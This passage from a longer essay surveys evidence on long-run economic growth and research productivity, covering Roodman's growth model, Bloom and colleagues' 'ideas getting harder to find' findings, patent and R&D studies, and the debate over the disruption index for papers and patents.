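If past growth came in separate jumps, another jump could still follow. Each of Hanson's main growth modes grew about a hundred times faster than the last. Applying the same ratio again, he estimated that a new mode might double output every one to two weeks. The December 2000 version of the paper gives a doubling time of days and adds that the evidence for this is weak. The estimate extrapolates from two or three earlier transitions.

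### Roodman's model of growth with random shocks

Chance events also matter, because a plague that kills inventors today slows growth for generations. Kremer's regression treated each period's error as a separate disturbance and so missed this effect. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, developed a model that includes it. Roodman reissued the paper in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. The model is roughly:

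g = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills. Random shocks arrive continuously, and each changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. Roodman adapted the mathematics from models used to price financial options. He tested both his method and Kremer's type of regression on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. His method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for the regression.

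Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 10,000 BCE, about 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, for a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion. In 2019, GWP was $73.6 trillion (all figures in 1990 dollars). Roodman gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones and used one observation per decade after 1950.

The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Real output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories the fitted model generated. Starting from 2019, the median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Assuming the model is correct, the probability of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69, but the main reason for doubt is that the model may be wrong.

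The date ranged only from 2043 to 2050 when Roodman raised or lowered the early figures in line with their uncertainty. Other changes moved it more. When he started the series at a million BCE and used yearly data after 1950, the median moved to 2060, and the estimated chance that humanity would never take off was 97.8 per cent. When he ended the preferred series in 2000 instead of 2019, the median moved 16 years earlier, to 2031.

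Roodman also tested whether growth in particular periods departed from the earlier pattern. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 futures, and found the percentile at which the real value fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, even though the later fits already included the earlier surprises. The last four values, all since 1990, fell at low percentiles. The Industrial Revolution was thus more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

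The forecast implies faster growth than the economy has recently had. Ignoring losses and shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 28 years must already be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. The economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, a curve with the same B would reach infinity in about 50 years, near 2069. The 2047 date is based on the size of the economy in 2019, with no special weight given to its growth rate at the time.

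Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important at high growth rates, such as the time people need to adopt inventions, or limits on energy and natural resources. In one simulation he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output took off and then collapsed. He concludes that growth with strong feedback is unstable and could end in a boom or a crash.

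### A long trend or a single transition

Later in 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the evidence for any such trend in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He agreed that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. He thought a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well.

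Garfinkel's main argument is that the early population data are unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Agreement between sources does little to confirm the figures, since many authors copied or adjusted earlier estimates. He also found that the better-grounded archaeological series were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. When he fitted the growth equation to population before 1700, B was somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth.

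In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this and noted that an error of 1.5 times in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration before 1500. Kremer's figures put population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the middle figure were 1.5 times higher, at 255 million, growth would have fallen from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. Roodman used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 per cent for the year 1, so the data can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down.

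Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed about what to believe when the data are this poor. Christiano thought it was better to start by assuming continuous but noisy acceleration. A model with three exponential periods has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. People also take such models seriously largely because they already think of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sudden, an impression based on much the same guesswork as the figures. After 1500, where the data are better, growth kept accelerating in a way that three exponentials fit badly.

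Garfinkel answered that one equation with fixed constants is unlikely to describe hunting, farming and industrial societies, because they differ too much. He also doubted that growth during a transition lasting several centuries should look like a sum of exponentials, so a poor fit to that curve after 1500 would not count against a transition.

Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but added two points. First, Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, but any positive B gives accelerating growth, and Roodman's own estimate was about 0.5. Second, a proper test has to specify how the errors should behave. Otherwise any curve fits the data, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. For instance, a curve that levelled off in 1950 would leave only positive errors after that date, which would show that it had the wrong shape.

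By that standard, Roodman's own model also falls short, since three high values in a row are unlikely if errors are independent. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. Philippon found three upward steps in yearly productivity gains, which also suggests episodic acceleration.

Newer regional evidence also fits a jump in the growth rate. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that the population of northern South America grew by about 0.8 per cent a century until about 3,600 years ago, and by about 11 per cent a century afterwards. But its model assumes two constant growth rates with one change between them, so it would have shown a jump even if growth had accelerated gradually.

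Even a clear jump would not rule out feedback, because a single process could produce a long flat stretch followed by a take-off. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives a curve in which the growth rate has a constant part and a part that rises with population. Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and the constant part dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as the second part becomes larger.

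We can be confident that growth was much faster after 1800 than in any earlier millennium. The evidence that a single law connects size and growth over ten thousand years is much weaker, because the errors in the underlying figures could easily be larger than the supposed effect.

### How well population and output stand for problem-solving

Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so a better way of growing wheat led mainly to more people. Population was therefore a usable, though indirect, measure of technology. If land's share of output was about a third, as Kremer assumed, population grew three times as fast as technology. Population growth of 0.037 per cent a year would mean that technology improved by about 0.012 per cent a year.

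The demographic transition, in which families have fewer children as countries grow richer, ended this relationship. In Kremer's extended model, incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can respond, and richer parents eventually choose smaller families. The fall in population growth since 1968 therefore doesn't show that people are solving fewer problems, although it does mean fewer potential inventors later.

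GWP avoids this difficulty for recent periods because it includes income per person. For early periods, it can't independently confirm the population series because it is mostly derived from that series. The economic historian Brad De Long explained on Equitable Growth that he estimated early world output by multiplying population by an income per person derived largely from Malthusian theory.

Modern GWP has a different problem, because it includes catch-up growth. When a factory in a poor country adopts a method that richer countries have used for decades, world output rises, but nobody has found a new solution. Catch-up growth therefore makes humanity's problem-solving look faster than it is if a problem counts only once, when someone first solves it. It does belong in the total if every household without clean water counts as a separate problem.

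GWP also misses much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman reports that De Long allowed for this by multiplying growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four. That adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, a large correction for something no one has measured directly. Roodman left the correction out because products had also improved before 1800 and he could not tell by how much.

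Output per person in the richest countries is less affected by catch-up and by population growth. Roodman fitted his model to French incomes as a stand-in for these countries, but the fit was poor, and in the typical simulated history income became infinite before 6600 BCE. American output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, so the amount added each year has risen while the percentage rate has stayed steady. The growth rate does not measure how much more research was needed to keep it steady.

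## Whether each researcher now achieves less

American living standards have grown steadily for 150 years, but the country now has far more researchers than it did a century ago. If growth comes from research, each researcher must be adding less to it than before. Economists disagree about why. Some conclude that new ideas have become harder to find. Others think that firms find ideas as easily as ever but get less growth from them, or that the answer depends on how one measures an idea.

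### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the product of two things:

TFP growth = research productivity × effective researchers

Dividing both sides by the number of effective researchers gives a definition of research productivity:

research productivity = TFP growth ÷ effective researchers

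The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A country that spends $10 billion when skilled workers earn $100,000 has 100,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. Dividing by the wage also adjusts for talent, as long as pay reflects ability, because a weaker researcher on half the salary counts as half a researcher. If total factor productivity grows by 2 per cent a year with 100,000 effective researchers, and still grows by 2 per cent with 200,000, research productivity has halved.

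For the United States, Bloom and colleagues used national figures for investment in intellectual property. Most of this is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. From the 1930s to the 2000s, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year. The rise in researchers would have cut research productivity 23-fold even if growth in total factor productivity (TFP) had not slowed. Slower TFP growth explains the remaining factor of about 1.8 (41 divided by 23).

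The result is evidence against an influential model that Paul Romer published in 1990. In that model, a constant number of researchers can keep the economy growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. A 23-fold rise in research should therefore have made TFP grow 23 times as fast.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Defenders of Romer's approach replied that research productivity can seem to fall when researchers are spread over more products. Suppose an economy has ten products, and ten researchers improve each of them by 2 per cent a year. Later it has twenty products, again with ten researchers each. The number of researchers has doubled and growth is still 2 per cent, so research productivity seems to have halved, although the researchers on each product achieve as much as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual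 technologies, where an increase in the number of products could not distort the result.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. The increase was 8-fold when they counted each firm's R&D only in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader definition.

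| Area | Period | Measure of output | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | TFP growth | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
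| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number approved | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
| 469 listed firms | Three decades | Percentage growth in sales | 3.8-fold | Fell 9.2-fold |

Among the crops, cotton is the only one for which research productivity did not fall, and only when the count includes research on pesticides and other crop protection. With seed research alone, productivity fell 3.8-fold for cotton too.

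The medical results are less reliable because Bloom and colleagues had no good figures for research spending by disease, so they measured effort by the number of publications instead. For cancer, research productivity fell 4.8-fold if they counted only publications on clinical trials, but 1.2-fold if they counted all publications. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can become easier for a while.

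The firm data cover a wider range of industries, but sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues kept such firms and set any growth below 1 per cent to 1 per cent, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold over three decades.

### Percentages or amounts

Most of these results measure output as a percentage. Bloom and colleagues admit that ideas have no natural unit, so they define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. By this definition, a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. They call the definition a convenience and say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series questioned why this should be the benchmark.

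Scott Alexander reported one defence of measuring progress in percentages in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), after attending a conference on the paper. Many people asked Michael Webb, a co-author, why he compared a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of researchers. Webb answered that a discovery usually shrinks transistors by some percentage. If a new material makes them 5 per cent smaller along one dimension, about 5 per cent more will fit on the chip, whether it previously held a hundred or a million.

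*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this choice matters. The table applies both units to the paper's figures for Moore's law, with every index set to 1 in 1971.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers | 1 | 18 |
| Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Percentage growth per researcher | 1 | 0.056 |
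| Transistors added per year | 1 | 1,155,546 |
| Transistors added per researcher | 1 | 64,197 |

Research productivity fell 18-fold when measured in percentages but rose 64,197-fold when measured in transistors. Guzey and colleagues conclude that a researcher can get any result by choosing a suitable unit.

That goes too far, because the choice of unit reverses the result for chips but not for corn or the American economy as a whole. The amount added each year is the current level times the percentage growth rate, so the changes in the two measures of research productivity differ only by the factor by which the level has grown. For transistors that factor is over a million, which more than offsets an 18-fold fall. But TFP growth of about 1.5 per cent a year only triples TFP between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 41-fold fall in percentage terms is still about a 14-fold fall in absolute terms.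 Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so the change of unit at most halves the 52-fold fall for corn.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the unit changes between case studies. For life expectancy, Bloom and colleagues count years gained instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has historically risen by a steady number of years. Guzey and colleagues point out that choosing a unit to match the historical trend makes output constant by design, so measured research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. This is a good reason not to compare the size of the fall in productivity in medicine with that in chips. Within medicine, the result still shows that the same yearly gain in life expectancy now takes more research.

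Alexander thought the fall was unsurprising. He calculated that if growth rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the American economy would now be growing by about 50 per cent a year. Ancient Greece had perhaps a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet it seems unlikely that we make a thousand times as many great discoveries. He concluded that, by default, we should expect steady progress from an exponentially growing workforce.

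These comparisons make constant research productivity look implausible, but they don't show how fast it should fall. Alexander's preferred explanation for the decline is that people make the easy discoveries first. A man examining his own urine discovered phosphorus in the 1670s, while discovering element 117 required a rare isotope from Tennessee, two Russian facilities and an international team. Alexander rejects the idea that universities have simply become worse at research, because the same pattern appears in so many fields and periods. Bad institutions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could still be part of it.

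### An equation for how quickly ideas get harder

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts the difficulty of finding ideas into one equation:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually estimate from TFP, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication, since some researchers may make the same discoveries. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. In Romer's model, β is 0.

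If λ is 1, the data give a β of about 3 for the American economy and 0.2 for Moore's law. When the stock of ideas doubles, the same number of researchers produce growth at one-eighth of the previous rate in the economy and 87 per cent of it in chips. β is lower for chips, even though their research productivity fell faster, because chips also improved much faster. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor numbers grew by 35 per cent, and 7/35 is 0.2. In the economy as a whole, it fell by about 5 per cent a year while TFP grew by 1.5 per cent. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip firms kept expanding their research because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

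The equation also addresses the dispute over whether to measure progress in percentages or absolute amounts. Multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute amount added each year, R^λ × A^(1 − β). If β is below 1, as it is for chips, a larger stock helps researchers add more in absolute terms, even as their percentage contribution falls. If β is above 1, both the absolute and percentage contributions fall as the stock grows. Jones points out that the American estimate is well above 1, so even equal absolute improvements in productivity are getting harder.

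To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that A grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the first equation must then be constant too, so R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. In the long run, R therefore grows at the population growth rate, n. If output per person is proportional to A^σ, where σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output, then:

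long-run growth of output per person = σ × λ × n ÷ β

If σ and λ equal 1, β equals 3, and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, output per person grows by a third of a per cent a year and doubles in about 210 years. If β were 0.2 instead, output per person would grow by 5 per cent a year. If the population stops growing, the long-run growth rate is zero for any positive β.

American output per person has grown much faster than a third of a per cent a year. Jones explains the difference by dividing the growth since 1950 into its sources.

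| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

He concludes that population growth explains only around 20 per cent of the total, though his rounded figures give 15. The other sources cannot continue indefinitely, because people can't spend ever more years in school, and the shares of people in work and in research can't exceed 100 per cent. If all of these stopped rising, growth would eventually fall from 2 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent.

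Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The split between population growth and the rising share of researchers depends on an assumed value of one-third for σ × λ ÷ β. The misallocation figure comes mainly from a study of how reduced discrimination against women and Black Americans improved the use of talent. The larger point depends less on exact figures, because schooling and employment rates clearly rose and cannot rise indefinitely.

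Growth in ideas could slow quickly or very gradually. If ideas are growing by 2 per cent a year and their long-run rate is 1 per cent, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway, to 1.5 per cent, when β is 3, and about 200 years when β is 0.2.

### Patents as a direct measure of ideas

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth in output, so anything that stops good ideas from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. If researchers developed better seeds but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall. The magazine Asterisk uses this example to argue that the real bottleneck is in markets.

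Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked US patents to census records on American firms from 1977 to 2021. They used patents as their measure of ideas, and tested separately whether research still led to patents and whether patents were still associated with growth.

On the first step, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. This ratio fell among publicly traded firms, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. Patents cited by other firms also rose per dollar, as did "breakthrough" patents, which differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Both increases occurred even among publicly traded firms.

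Fort and colleagues also found that, within the same firm, 10 per cent more R&D spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 per cent more by the 2010s. They then tested whether firms were producing fewer patents for reasons unrelated to their own research effort, and found a statistically significant long-term decline in only two of 18 tests. However, one of those two was the most direct test, which compared ordinary patents with R&D spending.

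The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. The decline after the early 1990s was in the growth common to all patenting firms, after allowing for their patents, size and age. If patents had become more trivial, their link with growth should have weakened, so the figures are some evidence that they had not. But the link is a correlation, and a firm may patent more because it is already doing well.

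These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than the two papers' titles suggest. A patent count measures absolute output, while Bloom's research productivity measures percentage growth per unit of research. Suppose a firm has 100 patents, spends $10 million a year on research and adds 10 patents a year. Later it has 400 patents, spends $20 million a year and adds 20 patents a year. It gets one patent per million dollars in both periods. But annual growth in its stock of patents has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent while spending has doubled, so percentage growth per dollar is a quarter of what it was. In Jones's equation, constant patents per researcher correspond to a β of 1 when λ is 1. Ideas are then no harder to find, but exponential growth still needs an exponentially growing number of researchers.

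Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents a year do not guarantee a higher growth rate of patents. But they add that the stock of American patents grew faster over their period, which is hard to reconcile with steadily worsening prospects for invention. R&D spending roughly tripled, however, so percentage growth per dollar fell unless the growth rate of the stock also tripled.

It is still unclear why overall growth slowed while firms' patents remained linked to growth. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies can keep competitors from using theirs. Asterisk cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Either change would slow growth even if ideas had not become harder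 to find.

### Higher returns for firms

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) starts from a different objection. If research productivity at private firms were really falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but they increased them.

Ando and colleagues used census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how a factory's TFP changed with its parent firm's R&D. Doubling R&D was associated with about 0.7 per cent higher TFP in the first period, which ended in 1991, and 1.3 per cent in the last, which began in 2008. If R&D loses 15 per cent of its value each year, the return on an additional dollar of accumulated R&D rose from 8.8 to 23.5 cents of revenue a year. Other assumptions about that loss gave different returns, but they still rose over time. The TFP estimates also rose when the researchers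 used changes in tax credits to predict R&D, which makes it less likely that the trend arises because successful firms spend more on research.

Such high returns should have led firms to invest more until the return fell to the cost of research. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of R&D had both fallen, so Ando and colleagues concluded that another cost must have risen. They attribute the gap to faster obsolescence, meaning that rivals replace a firm's products sooner. A separate estimate, based on how firms respond to their rivals' R&D, also showed a sharp rise in obsolescence.

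Faster obsolescence can explain why research is profitable for firms but does little for the whole economy. Ando and colleagues argue that faster obsolescence slows the accumulation of useful R&D and shortens the life of each innovation. A firm may earn a high return by winning customers with a slightly better product, but part of that return is profit its rivals lose.

Their results are also compatible with falling research productivity in Bloom's sense. In the equation they estimate, a firm's TFP depends on its accumulated R&D, and each 1% increase in that R&D raises TFP by a small percentage. A firm whose accumulated R&D stays constant therefore gets no further growth from it. If the effect of R&D doubled, the same percentage increase in accumulated R&D would produce twice as much growth, but the firm would still have to keep increasing it.

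### How far the measurements can be trusted

Guzey and colleagues reject total factor productivity (TFP) altogether as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although Italians had clearly gained new technology. TFP also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia.

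These examples show that TFP is a poor guide to innovation over a decade or in a single country, but they do much less to explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Research productivity would have stayed constant only if true TFP growth in the 2000s had been 23 times its rate in the 1930s. The uncounted benefits of the internet are probably large, but not nearly large enough to close that gap.

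Guzey and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would eliminate the 18-fold rise in effort behind Moore's law. They started with Bloom's own lower estimate of an 8-fold rise. Assuming that half of the remaining research concerned other uses of semiconductors reduced this to 4-fold. They then assumed that the average researcher had become four times less productive as the best engineers moved to software, which left no rise. Finally, they assumed that ageing firms had made research twice as hard, which would mean that ideas themselves had become twice as easy to find. They offered this as a test of robustness and said they did not believe that effort had stayed constant.

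Guzey and colleagues published their essay with a reply from Bloom and his co-authors, who asked whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. They also argued that linear growth in some fields strengthens their case, because if research must grow exponentially to produce even linear progress, exponential progress must be harder still.

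The reply defends the claim about exponential growth well, but it doesn't show that individual ideas have become harder to find in every field. The case studies also can't show whether new fields open up fast enough to replace exhausted ones. To address that question, Bloom and colleagues rely on economy-wide figures, and therefore on TFP.

### What happens to the total

The United States had 23 times as many effective researchers in the 2000s as in the 1930s, but research productivity was one forty-first as high, so TFP's percentage growth rate was about 56 per cent of its earlier level. Because TFP had roughly tripled, however, the absolute gain each year was about 1.7 times as large. That last figure is rough, and Philippon's finding that TFP has grown linearly since about 1930 implies that yearly gains hardly changed. Either way, the total yearly gain declined far less than the gain per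 researcher, if it declined at all.

Between the late 1970s and the 2010s, R&D spending in Fort and colleagues' data almost tripled and patents per dollar rose by half, so the number of patents a year roughly quadrupled. American problem-solving therefore accelerated in absolute terms if each patent counts as one solved problem, but not if the measure is growth in output.

These figures count only American research, although Americans also use ideas from abroad. Humanity's total research output depends on effort everywhere, and it can keep rising if China and India train more scientists or if AI takes over part of the work. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding AI researchers is the obvious remedy if low output per researcher limits growth, but may help less if something else does.

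According to Jones's equation, technological progress slows if research effort stops growing. With a β of 3 and a λ of 1, effort must grow three times as fast as technology to keep the percentage growth rate constant, and twice as fast to keep the absolute gain each year constant. If the number of researchers stays fixed from a point when technology is growing by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate falls to 0.25 per cent after a century, and the absolute gain each year falls by about 60 per cent. Technology would then be 59 per cent more advanced than at the start, compared with 170 per cent if growth had stayed at 1 per cent.

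## What papers and patents show

Productivity statistics reflect an idea only after it has raised output. Papers and patents appear sooner, and papers also cover fields that hardly affect output, such as history and pure mathematics. Researchers count papers and patents and study which older works they cite. The number of papers is growing fast, but several groups have found that the average paper changes its field less than it used to. Critics say much of this measured decline comes from faulty records and longer reference lists.

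### Counting publications

The world's annual output of scientific publications roughly tripled between 2000 and 2021, growing by 5.5 per cent a year. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, calculated this from the Web of Science, a large commercial database. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites growth of about 4.1 per cent a year for the whole modern era, 5 per cent since 1945, and 8 to 9 per cent since 1980. He attributes part of the recent acceleration to changes in measurement, because databases now cover more journals, conference papers and preprints.

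Publication counts measure activity rather than discovery, because researchers decide how much to put into each paper. A team can report three related experiments in one paper or in three, and splitting them triples its count without adding a discovery. Universities and funders reward long publication lists, so researchers have a reason to split their work.

The count is also a poor measure of efficiency. In the 47 countries that Tijssen and colleagues examined, the number of university researchers doubled while publications tripled. Publications per researcher rose 65 per cent, from 2.0 a year to 3.3, although the rise levelled off after 2015. University research spending also tripled, so publications per unit of spending hardly changed. Neither ratio measures how many problems the research solved.

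### How the disruption index works

The disruption index, or CD index, is an attempt to measure whether a paper changed its field. If a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing the work it built on. If it adds to earlier work, they should cite both. The usual version looks at papers published in the five years after the paper in question, here called P, and sorts them into three groups:

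- F is the number that cite P but none of P's references.
- B is the number that cite both P and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of P's references but not P.

The index is then:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Suppose P cites two older papers, X and Y, and five later papers cite P or its references.

| Later paper | What it cites | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | F |
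| 2 | P | F |
| 3 | P | F |
| 4 | P and X | B |
| 5 | Y | R |

P scores (3 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.4. The scale runs from −1 for a paper that purely consolidates earlier work to 1 for one that purely disrupts it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. An important paper can still score low. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, but it also led to a Nobel Prize.

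### The reported decline

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 for social science papers and from 0.36 to zero for physical science papers. Patent scores fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. The wording of titles also became less varied, which fits the idea that fewer authors were introducing new concepts. The paper's conclusion came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist.

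The average declined, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a growing literature. Taken at face value, the 2023 result shows that disruptive research continued at a steady absolute rate but needed many more researchers to sustain it.

### Missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces most of the decline to faulty records. If a database loses P's reference list in the example above, nobody can place a later paper in group B or R. All four papers that cite P then go into F, and P scores 4 ÷ 4, the maximum of 1. If such gaps are more common in older records, the average score will fall as record-keeping improves.

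The original charts left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 because of a bug in the plotting software, but the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them from the averages, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

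*Nature* published a version of this critique in August 2026 under a milder title, according to which such errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Holst's co-author Vincent Ginis said the correction does not show science becoming more groundbreaking either, according to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' own data were poor. Holst and colleagues had relied partly on SciSciNet, a free database, and a fifth of the entries that Park and colleagues could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books, which have no references in the first place. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them.

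Park and colleagues then reran their analysis of the Web of Science with the critics' adjustment for papers without references. The average score still fell by a statistically significant 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They point out that this drop is about as large as the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their papers' titles suggest. The original averages fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the field, so the adjusted decline of 0.082 is less than half the smallest of these. Part of the difference comes from other controls in the adjusted model. With more than 22 million papers, even a small decline will be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more than its significance. The comparison with Nobel winners could mean that 0.082 is a large decline, but it could equally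 mean that the index does not separate Nobel-winning work from ordinary work very well.

### Longer reference lists

A second bias, which would remain even with perfect records, arises because authors now cite far more papers than they used to (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*). The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

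Suppose that P had also cited a popular paper, Z, which 45 other later papers cite without citing P. R rises from 1 to 46, and P's score falls from 0.4 to 2 ÷ 50, or 0.04, although P's own readers treat it exactly as before. Rewriting the index shows why this happens:

CD = [(F − B) ÷ (F + B)] ÷ [1 + R ÷ (F + B)]

The first bracket always lies between −1 and 1. Petersen and colleagues argue that R ÷ (F + B) grows in proportion to the average length of reference lists, so the second bracket keeps growing and pushes scores towards zero. The averages in the 2023 study did end at or close to zero.

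To test this, they compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with articles in PNAS Plus, its online format, which were longer and had more references but were otherwise similar. They concluded that longer reference lists lower the score. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for this effect, and found almost no trend apart from a slight rise in disruptiveness after 2005.

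Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline. They add that Petersen and colleagues excluded papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. The objection is fair, so Petersen and colleagues' analysis cannot rule out a real decline before 1995, but it does cast doubt on the claim that the decline continued afterwards.

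Park and colleagues also tried a version of the index without R, and scores still fell, though by less. Petersen and colleagues had already argued that citation inflation can explain this smaller decline too.

### Whether the index measures disruption

Other critics doubt that citation patterns reveal disruption at all. Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, describe four kinds of paper that could score highly without overturning anything:

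- papers that give an old idea a new name
- famous papers that authors cite out of habit or to show allegiance
- papers that fail to cite relevant earlier work
- reviews that summarize earlier work so well that later authors cite only the review

They note that the social sciences, where they expect such papers to be especially common, have the highest scores of any field. They present the four types as hypotheses and have not measured how common each one is. The argument is also stronger against comparisons between fields than against the trend over time. Such papers would produce a decline only if they became rarer, and nothing suggests that academics now rename old ideas less often.

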